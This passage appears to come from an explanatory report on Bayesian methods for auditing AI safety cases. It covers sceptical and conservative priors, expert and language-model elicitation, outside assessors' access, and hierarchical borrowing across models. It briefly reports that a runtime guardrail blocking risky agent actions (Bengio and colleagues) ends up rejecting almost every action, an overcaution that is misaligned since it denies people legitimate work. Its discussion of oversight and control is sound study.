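Each z is a number of standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution. The values depend on γ, the false positive rate α and the probability β of missing the hoped-for effect. If γ is 5%, α is 5% (split between the two tails) and β is 10%, the ratio is (1.645 / (1.960 + 1.282))², or about 26%. The sceptic therefore reasons as if a quarter of the trial had already been run and had shown no benefit.

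FDA says in its 2026 draft that sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development but could suit some cases, such as when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed. They can also reduce the chance that a lucky run of good results stops a trial early.

In the AI audit, the enthusiast might give all 3,000 old tests full weight. The sceptic might use Beta(1, 99), which has a mean failure rate of 1%. The table shows the probability each would assign to a failure rate below 0.1%.

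| Result | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 9% | 95% |
| No failures in 300 tests | 33% | 96% |
| 1 failure | 6% | 84% |
| 2 failures | 0.8% | 64% |
| 3 failures | 0.1% | 42% |

After a clean audit, the sceptic and the enthusiast would still disagree widely. It would take about 2,900 clean tests to convince the sceptic, almost as many as with no prior. The enthusiast is just as hard to persuade, and would still give the claim a 42% chance after three failures, which is ten times the rate the claim allows.

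Sceptical reviewers should also have to justify their priors. *Bayesian methods in HTA* recommends taking a prior seriously only if its author states the evidence for it. A reviewer who expects a failure rate of 1% should be able to point to similar fixes that only partly worked. Otherwise, a reviewer could block any model by choosing a pessimistic enough prior.

Readers may agree with neither side. Grieve (2016), in *Idle thoughts of a 'well-calibrated' Bayesian in clinical drug development*, notes that analysts rarely let readers change the prior and draw their own conclusions. AI auditors could easily allow this, because anyone who knows how many tests the developer ran on each model, and how many failed, could repeat the calculations in a spreadsheet.

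### Can experts put a number on a whole safety case?

Besides the prior, a reviewer of a safety case has to judge many things, including whether the scenarios resemble real use, whether the graders recognise failures and whether the argument has gaps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to combine such judgements into one overall probability.

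Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and assessing safety cases. Assessors check that the argument is logically sound, weigh the evidence, look for reasons the argument might be wrong (called "defeaters"), and decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They can also give each part of the argument a probability and combine these into a probability for the main claim.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an existing template for a cyber-misuse case. The template's main claim is that releasing an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it. The first is that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, in which the system is considered safe because it cannot cause the harm.

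The overall probability measures confidence in the argument and is separate from any probability within the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the forecast. In the running example, the 95% posterior probability assumes that the prior and the tests are sound. A reviewer who is 90% sure of those assumptions can have at most about 86% confidence overall (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855).

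Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities for a small part of the case, with seven components that all had to be true. One method multiplies the seven probabilities together, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. To reach 95% overall, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every component:

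0.993⁷ = 0.952, and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951.

With 95% confidence in each of the seven components, multiplying the confidences would give only 70% overall, and adding the doubts would give 65%. A full safety case has many more parts. If it had 50 that all had to be true, each would need about 99.9% confidence to give 95% overall.

An expert who claims 99.3% confidence expects to be wrong about once in 140 such judgements. Nobody has a long enough record of judging frontier AI systems to show that their judgements are that reliable. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could achieve such high confidence, especially about uncertain future events.

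The requirement may be less severe for other kinds of argument. Two independent arguments for the same claim, each 90% certain, would leave only a 1% chance that both are wrong. But arguments about one AI system often depend on the same tests or assumptions, so they may well fail together. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that the result might improve if the claim included a numerical target, such as the AI developer's 0.1%.

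They still found the exercise useful because it can help developers see which doubts matter most. They suggest that a developer choosing which defeater to investigate first should consider how much it would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve.

Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber-misuse template because its claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. An expert could still give that claim a probability of 99%, but a reviewer would not know the reasoning behind that number.

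They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. An elicited probability could easily serve this purpose. If a board requires 95% and the experts know it, a company can keep revising the component probabilities until the total reaches 95%. The experts should therefore record their probabilities before anyone calculates the total.

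### Could language models replace the experts?

Barrett and colleagues worried that outsiders cannot reproduce a human expert's judgement and may not be able to follow the reasoning behind it. They therefore adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, often over several rounds. In the adapted version, language models replace all the experts.

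Barrett and colleagues consider this method reproducible and potentially more transparent than a human panel, and recommend studying it further. A reviewer with the same models and instructions could repeat the process, read the models' stated reasons and see how the estimate changes with different evidence. Repeating a human panel would be slow and expensive, and its members would remember their earlier answers.

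A panel can give reproducible estimates that are wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so ten of them may make the same mistake, and their agreement may provide little more evidence than a single answer. The shared error that worried Moyé could therefore be worse for a panel of models than for a panel of doctors. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its estimate.

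Because a panel of models costs little to run, a developer could run it 50 times with slightly different instructions and report the most favourable result. The developer should therefore fix the instructions, models and number of runs in advance, as FDA expects for human elicitation. Seed questions about past audits would help show whether the panel's estimates deserve any weight, provided the answers were not in the models' training data. Until a panel has passed such a test, its estimates are more useful for finding weak points in a safety case than for tightening an upper bound.

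### Who could agree to a prior for AI?

Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for flaws in its safety case, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Agreeing to a prior requires more than looking for flaws. FDA reviewers can examine the earlier evidence, negotiate before the trial begins and reject an application if the prior is unconvincing. Whoever reviews priors for AI safety cases would need similar powers.

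Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers the most access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. With their access, METR's staff could probably find out whether the 3,000 old tests came from every model that received the fix or only from those that passed.

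OpenAI's four embedded assessors, one of which is METR, each work within a scope agreed with the company, so an assessor might need to negotiate access to the records of earlier models before it could judge a prior. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The evidence for a prior may include results from unreleased models, and if OpenAI redacted those results, readers could not check the upper bound.

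Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist. The commitments are voluntary, and what the auditors may see and publish will presumably depend on their contracts.

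All these outsiders depend to some extent on the companies they examine, which grant them access and in some cases pay them. Drug companies also pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, but they cannot take their applications to a more lenient American regulator, whereas an AI company can usually choose a different auditor.

A few rules would make it harder for a developer to benefit from a convenient prior. Before the audit starts, the developer could give the assessor its prior, its rule for accepting the claim, and a list of every model that received the fix. The assessor could then write a sceptical prior, give reasons for it, and publish the results under both priors whatever the audit finds. The developer could redact details that would help attackers, but not the numbers of tests, failures and excluded models.

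The assessor would still need some way to refuse a prior. OpenAI already requires a safety review before it releases a model to the public, and it could agree not to count borrowed tests in that review unless the assessor had accepted the prior. Other companies could make the same promise, but only a law could stop them from withdrawing it when a release was at stake. If the company and the assessor cannot agree on a full prior, they may still agree on one or two specific beliefs, which can be enough for a more cautious calculation.

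## Can an assessor use partial beliefs instead of a full prior?

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates from 0 to 100%. Few experts have opinions that detailed, so statisticians usually fill the gaps with a convenient curve such as a beta distribution. After an audit that finds no failures, the conclusion about the failure rate can depend heavily on parts of the curve that don't reflect anyone's beliefs.

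In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one or two beliefs instead of a full prior, such as being 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.01%. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, so the assessor finds the one that gives the least favourable posterior and reports that result. Anyone who shares the stated belief should then be at least that confident, whatever else they believe.

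### A dispute over reactor software

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They were motivated by the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The software running the station's main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act), but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure.

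A review then found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted this less demanding target and licensed the reactor before extensive testing supported it.

Bishop and colleagues recalled an informal argument from that period. The experts were fairly confident that the software was better than one in 10,000, so to be safe they would claim only one in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. Could this reasoning ever be justified?

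Suppose an expert believes with probability t that the failure probability is at most e, and says nothing more. The worst prior that fits this belief puts t at e and the rest at certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

t × e + (1 − t).

The expert would have to be 99.91% sure of a belief about one in 10,000 to get this down to one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues conceded that the result was too conservative to be useful on its own.

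Clean tests quickly lower the worst-case chance of failure, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. For an expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.05%, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand starts at about 1.05% and falls to 0.057% after 50 clean tests.

### The worst prior for an upper bound

The AI developer instead wants the probability that the failure rate lies below a limit. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved the corresponding result for self-driving cars.

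Let p be the failure probability. The assessor believes with probability t that p is at most e, and the developer claims that p is at most b, where b is larger than e. After n clean tests, confidence in the claim is

G / (G + B).

G and B are totals of the prior weight at each value of p multiplied by (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean audit at that value. G covers values up to b, and B covers values above b. The worst prior makes G as small and B as large as the stated belief allows.

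The belief assigns probability t to values between 0 and e. All of these values satisfy the claim, but a clean audit is least likely at e, so G is smallest when all of t is at e. The remaining 1 − t can lie anywhere above e. Any of it between e and b would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Above b, a clean audit is most likely at the lowest values, so the worst prior puts the 1 − t just above b.

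The model is then either barely good enough to fit the belief or barely bad enough to break the claim, and the confidence is

t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − b)^n].

In the running example, b is 0.1%. Let e be 0.01%, ten times better than the claim, and let t be 90%. The chance of 300 clean tests is 0.970 at e and 0.741 at b, so the worst-case confidence is

0.9 × 0.970 / (0.9 × 0.970 + 0.1 × 0.741) = 0.92.

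The audit has raised it by only two percentage points. The table shows how the result changes with the strength of the initial belief.

| Belief that p is at most 0.01% | Worst-case confidence in 0.1% after 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | about 5,710 |
| 50% | 57% | about 3,270 |
| 70% | 75% | about 2,330 |
| 80% | 84% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | 92% | about 830 |

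If the assessor starts 90% sure, the developer needs 830 clean tests instead of the 2,995 required by a conventional analysis. The existing 300 would be enough only if the assessor started about 93.5% sure.

The gap between e and b matters as much as the strength of the belief. An assessor with 90% confidence in an e of 0.05% instead of 0.01% needs about 1,500 clean tests, and at 0.09% the number rises to about 7,500. When e is close to b, a clean audit is almost equally likely at both failure rates, so it gives little evidence for one over the other. Lowering e below 0.01% reduces the number of tests only slightly, because even an assessor who is 90% sure that the model never fails needs about 750.

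### Why a flat prior is not a cautious default

An assessor with a flat prior needs 2,994 clean tests to support the claim, while one who gives even odds that the model's failure rate is ten times lower than claimed needs 3,270. This is puzzling because the flat prior gives only a 0.01% probability that the failure rate is that low.

As with the mixture priors, a clean audit easily rules out the very high failure rates, where most of the flat prior's doubt lies. Very little of it lies just above 0.1%. If an assessor kept only the flat prior's 0.01% belief and let the rest of the probability fall in the worst place, the claim would need about 13,500 clean tests.

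Salako and Muhammad (2025) made a similar comparison in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, for a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under a flat prior, supporting this claim takes 4,602 failure-free demands. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and looked for the worst prior that matched them. The requirement rose to 46,861. The difference of more than 42,000 demands comes entirely from the flat prior's shape within those ranges.

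Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argued that a flat prior looks more cautious than it is. They considered an assessor who believes the software may have no faults. Suppose the assessor gives this a probability of 50%, uses a flat prior for the case where faults exist, and then sees 300 clean tests. The probability of another 300 clean tests is then 99.8%, whereas the worst prior with the same 50% belief gives 83%.

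The problem also arises in machine learning. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that flat and Jeffreys priors may introduce "dangerously optimistic bias" when a system has few or no failures. A reviewer who accepts a flat prior because it seems neutral is therefore making a substantial assumption in the developer's favour.

### How pessimism can produce optimism

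The same effect can mislead an assessor who is trying to be careful. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the failure probability is 0.01% and has to choose a failure probability for the remaining 10% of their belief. Choosing a high one seems cautious.

| Failure rate in the other 10% of cases | Chance that the first case fails, before the audit | Confidence in 0.1% after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
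| Just above 0.1% | 0.019% | 92% |
| 0.36% | 0.045% | 96% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 1.0% | Almost 100% |

A clean audit removes an assessor's doubt that a model fails 10% of the time, but barely reduces doubt that its failure rate is just over the limit. The assessor therefore ends up more confident in the model when the initial doubt was about a much higher failure rate.

An assessor can still make this mistake with a proven worst-case prior if the proof was for a different question. The second row of the table is close to the worst prior for the chance that the next case fails, which is the quantity Bishop and colleagues studied. An assessor who used that prior for the developer's claim would report 96% and approve the model, although the stated belief guarantees only 92%. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the error in both directions. In our example, using the worst prior for the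 claim to predict the next case would give a failure chance of 0.017%, but the worst case is 0.023%.

Salako and Muhammad conclude that this conservatism is "relative, not absolute". Whether a prior is conservative depends on the test results, the beliefs the assessor can justify, the statistical model and the claim. They also point out that the worst prior does not describe the assessor's opinion. Nobody believes that a model must fail in either exactly 0.01% or just over 0.1% of cases. The assessor's opinion is the stated belief, and the two-point prior only shows how little that belief rules out.

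For the same reason, adding a belief can change the answer sharply. Suppose the assessor is again 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, but also thinks that a fix that fails tends to fail badly, and so assigns at least 5% probability to failure rates above 1%. The worst prior now has only 5% of its probability just above the limit, with the other 5% at about 1%. After 300 clean tests, the worst-case confidence rises from 92% to nearly 96%, which is enough for the claim.

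This second belief lets the developer pass, even though it sounds like bad news about the fix. It may well be reasonable if earlier fixes either worked or clearly failed. But a reviewer should ask for evidence of that pattern, since the developer has a strong incentive to claim this belief.

Salako and Muhammad's results cover any number of beliefs of this type, each assigning a probability to a range of failure rates. As the assessor uses more and narrower ranges, the worst-case answer approaches the answer from a full prior. The assessor can therefore add only as much detail as the evidence supports.

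A related approach, robust Bayesian analysis, reports the best case as well as the worst. With the single 90% belief and 300 clean tests, confidence could range from 92% to 100%. It could reach 100% because the remaining 10% of the probability might all lie between 0.01% and 0.1%. The width of the range shows how much the answer depends on what the assessor hasn't specified. A reviewer deciding whether to approve the model mainly needs the lower end.

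### Self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a widely cited RAND Corporation study of how far self-driving cars must travel to prove they are safe. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. Its engineers aimed to make them 100 times safer, and the assessor states a belief that they succeeded.

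| Method | Miles needed without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Conventional statistics (RAND) | 275 million |
| Flat prior | 275 million |
| Conservative method, 90% belief | 69 million |
| Conservative method, 10% belief | 476 million |

The flat prior and the conventional calculation give required mileages within one mile of each other. The conservative method can require more or fewer miles than either, depending on how sure the assessor was at the start. For comparison, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020.

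A 90% belief in a hundredfold improvement is very strong. It was based on separate safety subsystems, which might do nothing more than bring the car to a safe stop, rather than on the software that learns to drive. Engineers can keep such a subsystem simple, avoid machine learning in it and check it by established methods. The AI developer's fix changes the learned model itself, so this justification doesn't apply to it. The justification might apply to a simple external safeguard, such as a program that blocks certain commands.

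They also worked through less demanding requirements, for vehicles in restricted places such as farms and industrial sites. These examples include the same values of e and b as the AI audit above. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses these values again, with an 80% belief, for a car that moves to different driving conditions.

### What one failure does

If one of the 300 audit scenarios ends in failure, the worst-case confidence in the claim falls from 92% to zero, and no number of later clean tests can raise it. This happens because the worst prior now puts the 90% belief on a failure probability of zero, which the observed failure has ruled out.

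An assessor can avoid this by also stating a lowest plausible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues did so for cars, which can suffer a burst tyre or other mechanical failure however good the software is. If the AI assessor is certain that p is at least one in a million, a single failure in 300 tests leaves a confidence of 0.7%. Getting back to 95% would take a total of about 7,660 tests with no second failure, compared with about 4,700 under a flat prior.

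In the driving example, Zhao and colleagues considered a company whose cars had been involved in 43 fatalities and which wanted to claim a fatality rate 20% lower than human drivers'. The company would need 6.4 billion miles of driving under a flat prior and 79 billion under the conservative method with the 90% belief.

Strigini and Povyakalo defend this fragility. When a product with a reputation for being practically free of design faults fails, engineers normally take it out of service and look for the cause. They may repair the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior, or show that the failure had another cause. Either way, they discard the old argument. An AI developer whose model failed during the audit should probably do the same, because the failure is direct evidence that the fix did not fully work.

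### Too pessimistic to use?

Under this method, if the assessor's only belief concerns 0.01%, no amount of testing can support a bound below 0.01%. The worst-case prior puts no probability below that value, so even after a million clean tests, the worst-case confidence in a bound of 0.005% would be zero. Bishop and colleagues thought most real experts would find this unreasonable after seeing a long run of successes.

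They saw two possible solutions. The expert could state another belief about an even lower failure rate, but people judge such extreme probabilities badly. Or the expert could assign some probability to the system having no relevant faults at all, which requires a different kind of evidence.

Stating only one belief can also waste good data. Suppose the assessor accepts all 3,000 old tests at full weight. Added to a flat prior, they give a 90% probability that p is below 0.077%. If the assessor keeps only that figure from the distribution, supporting the claim of 0.1% takes about 3,200 new clean tests, more than it would take with no prior evidence. The method suits an assessor with a well-founded belief that the rate is far below the claim, but one who has many relevant test results should use the results themselves, suitably discounted.

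Strigini and Povyakalo call pessimism a "two-edged sword" because it prevents dangerous errors but may leave a prediction too weak to use. They suggest using the worst case more modestly, to check other people's priors. If a developer's full prior gives 99% and the worst case under the same main belief gives 92%, the difference comes from the rest of the developer's prior. A regulator can then ask the developer to defend that part.

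*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to gain confidence after release, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys a vehicle in stages. The first deployment is small to limit the risk, and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger one. With a 90% belief and a clean audit of 300, the AI developer needs about 530 more clean cases to reach 95%. It could collect them from a small group of users if someone checks every case for the failure and one failure at this stage would do little harm.

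All these figures assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

### The stated belief still needs evidence

The method is conservative about everything except the assessor's starting belief. Suppose an assessor claims to be 90% sure that a model's failure rate is at most 0.01%, when the evidence justifies only 70%. After 830 clean tests, the assessor would calculate 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, when only 83% is justified. The audit offers limited protection against this mistake, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 44% chance of passing all 830 tests.

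The old tests cannot justify a 90% belief that the failure rate is below 0.01%. Even at full weight, 3,000 clean tests added to a flat prior give only a 26% probability that the rate is that low. Reaching 90% would take about 23,000 clean tests, so the developer would need some other reason to expect such a low rate.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that earlier engineers checked in a similar way and believed to be free of safety faults. The assessor would find what fraction of them turned out to be free of such faults after long use, then lower that fraction to allow for doubts about the records. Established industries have some data of this kind, but Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledged that good evidence about how well development methods work was not widely available. They expected companies with thorough internal records to benefit first.

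They were also doubtful about relying on experts alone. An expert in critical software almost never learns the true failure rate of a reliable product, whereas weather forecasters and bookmakers soon find out whether their predictions were right.

Barrett and colleagues describe how, in some industries, a developer can justify a probability by following a safety standard that links a level of care to a level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, and having one might not help much, given Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about inferring reliability from a development method.

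Barrett and colleagues also report that the developers of Assurance 2.0 want a safety case to include a supporting argument for any probability it is meant to establish. The assessor's 90% belief should have such an argument too.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related technique to language models, using ranges of probabilities where an ordinary prior has single values. The assessor still has to justify the ranges.

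### A worst case over theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case reasoning to an AI agent's individual actions. They want a guardrail that estimates the risk of each proposed action while the agent is running and blocks any that are too risky.

They illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all of which fit the available data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates may understate the risk when the member who is right foresees harm. The committee can avoid this by adopting the highest estimate, since the true risk cannot be greater. But a single member with a far-fetched theory could then block everything, so the guardrail uses only theories that remain plausible.

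To decide which ones those are, it ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest risk predicted by any theory on this list is the bound. Bengio and colleagues proved that the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

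The true theory must therefore have a prior probability above zero. If that prior were 1%, a 95% guarantee would need α below 0.05%. If the designers left the true theory out, no value of α would work. Since nobody knows which theory is true, nobody can be sure that α is small enough.

Conservative Bayesian inference does not have this requirement. Its result holds for anyone who shares the stated belief, even though its worst prior puts weight on only two failure rates and the real one may be neither. The guardrail needs a full prior over theories of the world, which is far more than an assessor has to supply about one failure rate. But the guardrail can be applied to a particular action in a particular situation, whereas the assessor's bound covers only the average over the system's intended use.

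Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded and ended the game if a payout was too large. The agent had to learn which of 1,024 possible rules set the payouts, and began by giving each a probability of 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee would therefore need α below about 0.005%. The guardrail rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and the agent often caused an explosion. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an unsolved problem, and suggest that a mentor who shows the agent harmless behaviour might help limit it.

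## Does a fix that worked on other models count as evidence for this one?

A developer who has tried the same fix on several models can measure how much its effect varies between them. So far, the weight given to the 3,000 old tests has come from a reviewer's choice or an expert's opinion. With results from enough models, an analyst can estimate that weight from data, although the estimate is often small.

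### Tests, models and families

A hierarchical model is a statistical model with one layer for each source of variation. In the AI example, the bottom layer describes the tests of a single AI model, each of which fails with probability p. The middle layer describes how p differs between models in the same family, meaning models that one company built with similar data and methods. The top layer describes how families differ.

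Analysts usually work with log-odds in the upper layers. The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A failure rate of 5% corresponds to log-odds of −2.9, and a rate of 0.1% to −6.9. The structure is then

log-odds of failure = overall average + family's difference + model's difference.

The standard deviation of the last term, τ, controls how much the analyst borrows. If a model's own tests give an estimate with standard error s, the analyst gives that estimate a weight of about

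τ² / (τ² + s²)

and gives the rest of the weight to the family's average. When models in a family hardly differ, τ is close to zero and the analyst treats nearly all the tests as tests of one system. When they differ widely, each model's estimate depends almost entirely on its own tests.

For a new model without any tests, the analyst has only the family to go on. Suppose there are k earlier models, and the developer has tested each so heavily that its failure rate is practically certain. The prediction for the new model still has a variance of

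τ² × (1 + 1/k).

Testing more models would bring this down towards τ² but no lower, and further tests of the old models would not reduce it. If the typical model fails in 0.02% of cases after the fix and τ is 1, about one model in twenty still fails in more than 0.1% of cases. Without an audit, even a developer who knew exactly how failure rates vary across this family would fall just short of 95% confidence that a new model meets the 0.1% claim, although the typical model fails only a fifth as often as the claim allows.

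The tests of one model are often also grouped at several levels. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes evaluations in which a model answers the same item several times, and items are grouped into tasks and tasks into broader areas of ability. If an auditor ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and two runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 results would carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper bound after an audit with no failures would then be about 5% instead of 0.99%.

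Software for analysing such data exists, including *HiBayES*, a hierarchical framework for AI evaluations (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), but few evaluators use hierarchical methods. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods which ignore the layers in the data give biased estimates and can make two models look significantly different when they are not.

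Differences between model families can be large. *OpenGameEval* (2026) compared 13 models from four families on 84 programming tasks in a game engine. About 76% of the variation in ability was between families, even when the analysis did not assume that families mattered. Nobody seems to have made the same estimate for safety fixes. If the effects of a fix clustered by family as strongly as ability did, ten models from one family would provide about as much information about models in general as 1.3 unrelated models, though they would be a better guide to the next model in their own family.

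### Other plants' records

Nuclear engineers have long used hierarchical models, which they usually call two-stage models, because many components fail too rarely for engineers to estimate their failure rate from one plant's record. In the first stage, analysts estimate how a failure rate varies across similar plants. In the second, they update that distribution with the record of the plant they want to assess. *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2005) describes the method as standard practice and gives the German ZEDB project and the Swedish T-Book as examples. *Bayesian Analysis of Piping Failure Frequency Using OECD/NEA Data* applies the method to pipes and attributes the variation between plants to differences in construction, operation and maintenance.

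Allowing for this variation can greatly widen the interval around an estimate. In one ZEDB example, generator transformers failed nine times in about 4.8 million hours. If analysts assume that all the transformers have the same failure rate, the 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 3.1 failures per million hours. With the two-stage model, it runs from 0.3 to 5.7. The average hardly changes, but the ratio of the interval's top to its bottom rises from 3 to 17.

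The industry average can also be wrong for a particular plant. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats advice from researchers at Idaho National Laboratory to check that an industry-wide prior is consistent with the plant's own data before combining the two.

### Three perfect predecessors

The nuclear examples include some failures, but Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, studied the case in which neither the earlier products nor the new one has ever failed. They called products similar if an observer would have no preference when asked which would prove more reliable. This is essentially exchangeability.

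In their model, each product has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution that describes the whole product family. The observer does not know the distribution's parameters, a and b, and starts by treating all values within a chosen range as equally likely. Three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without failure. The table uses one such range and gives the chance that a fourth product will handle its next 10 million demands without failure.

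| Evidence | Chance of 10 million demands without failure |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Three earlier products' clean records | 75% |
| The new product's own clean record of 10 million demands | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

The 75% barely changed across eight choices of range, and the new product's own record always gave more than 90%. Littlewood and Wright concluded that evidence from earlier products raises confidence only modestly. It can still be worth having, because it cuts the remaining chance of failure from 4% to 1% and probably costs the developer little.

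A rough calculation explains the 75%. When a is small, a product from the family survives n demands with a probability of about n^(−a), apart from a factor that matters little. If all values of a between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, and k earlier products have each survived n demands, the chance that the next one does so is about

∫ n^(−(k+1)a) da / ∫ n^(−ka) da ≈ k/(k + 1).

With three products, this limit is 3/4, however long their records are. Littlewood and Wright conjectured the same limit. By this formula, a developer would need 19 earlier products with clean records to reach 95%.

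The 96% from the product's own record looks generous beside Littlewood and Strigini's earlier result, in which a failure-free period gave only even odds of another as long. It is higher because the prior allows for families in which many products are almost perfect, and a long clean record makes such a family much more likely. With b fixed at 1, the same kind of prior would give the AI developer's claim a probability of about 85% after 300 clean tests and no borrowing, compared with 26% from a flat prior. A reviewer should not accept this kind of prior as a neutral choice for an audit. Littlewood and Wright wrote that criticizing their results as not conservative enough would be in the spirit of their own aims. Even with their generous prior, earlier products played a limited role.

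Unlike the simple beta calculation, this prior also takes into account how many models the old tests came from. If all 3,000 came from one model, the new model has about a 57% chance of passing its own 300 tests, compared with about 91% if they came from ten models with 300 tests each.

### More products or more tests?

*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) combines this kind of model with conservative Bayesian inference. It considers a development process that produces some "perfect" products, which never fail however long they run. The assessor wants to know whether at least 90% of the products are perfect.

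In their simplest example, every imperfect product fails once in 1,000 demands. The assessor starts with 5% doubt that the process reaches 90% and 10% doubt that it reaches 99%. The table shows the worst-case doubt about the 90% figure after various clean records.

| Earlier products | Clean tests of each product | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

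Running a hundred times as many tests on each product made no visible difference to the doubt, while testing five times as many products cut it by a factor of more than 40. After 10,000 clean tests, an assessor can already be almost sure that a product fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Further tests on that product add nothing, because the remaining uncertainty is about what the process will produce next time.

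Long tests matter more when the remaining faults are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues also considered imperfect products that fail only once in a million demands. Testing fifty such products 10,000 times each reduced the doubt only slightly, to 4.8%, while testing ten products a million times each reduced it to 2.9%.

An AI audit of 300 tests lies between these cases. Suppose a fix either removes a failure completely or leaves a failure rate of 1%, and the assessor starts with the same doubts. If the 3,000 old tests all came from one model, the assessor's doubt that the fix works completely on at least 90% of models falls from 5% to 4.6%. If they came from ten models, with 300 tests each, it falls to 2.2%. If an unsuccessful fix leaves a failure rate of only 0.2%, the same tests on ten models reduce the doubt only to 3.4%, because more than half of the models with an unsuccessful fix would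 pass all 300 tests.

An assessor usually doesn't know how often an imperfect product fails. To avoid guessing, Zhao and colleagues used R, the probability that a product from the process is imperfect but still passes its tests. They found that if the assessor stated only one belief about R and one about the share of perfect products, a clean record could increase doubt, because under the worst-case prior the record came from a process that makes many reliable but imperfect products. To get useful results, they needed a second belief about the share of perfect products and a firm upper limit on R.

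That upper limit can decide the outcome. Zhao and colleagues imagined a nuclear regulator negotiating with a licensee, the company that runs the plant. Their evidence is 50 earlier products with clean records. The licensee starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the process's products are perfect, and the regulator starts with a 10% doubt. If both believe that R is below 1%, their doubts fall to about 0.05% and 0.12%. But if the regulator thinks R could be as high as 9.8%, its doubt rises from 10% to 11%, despite the 50 clean records.

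An AI reviewer would have good reason to allow a high R, because models with imperfect fixes will often pass 300 tests. The developer could lower R by running longer tests on each old model, which would take less effort than arguing over R.

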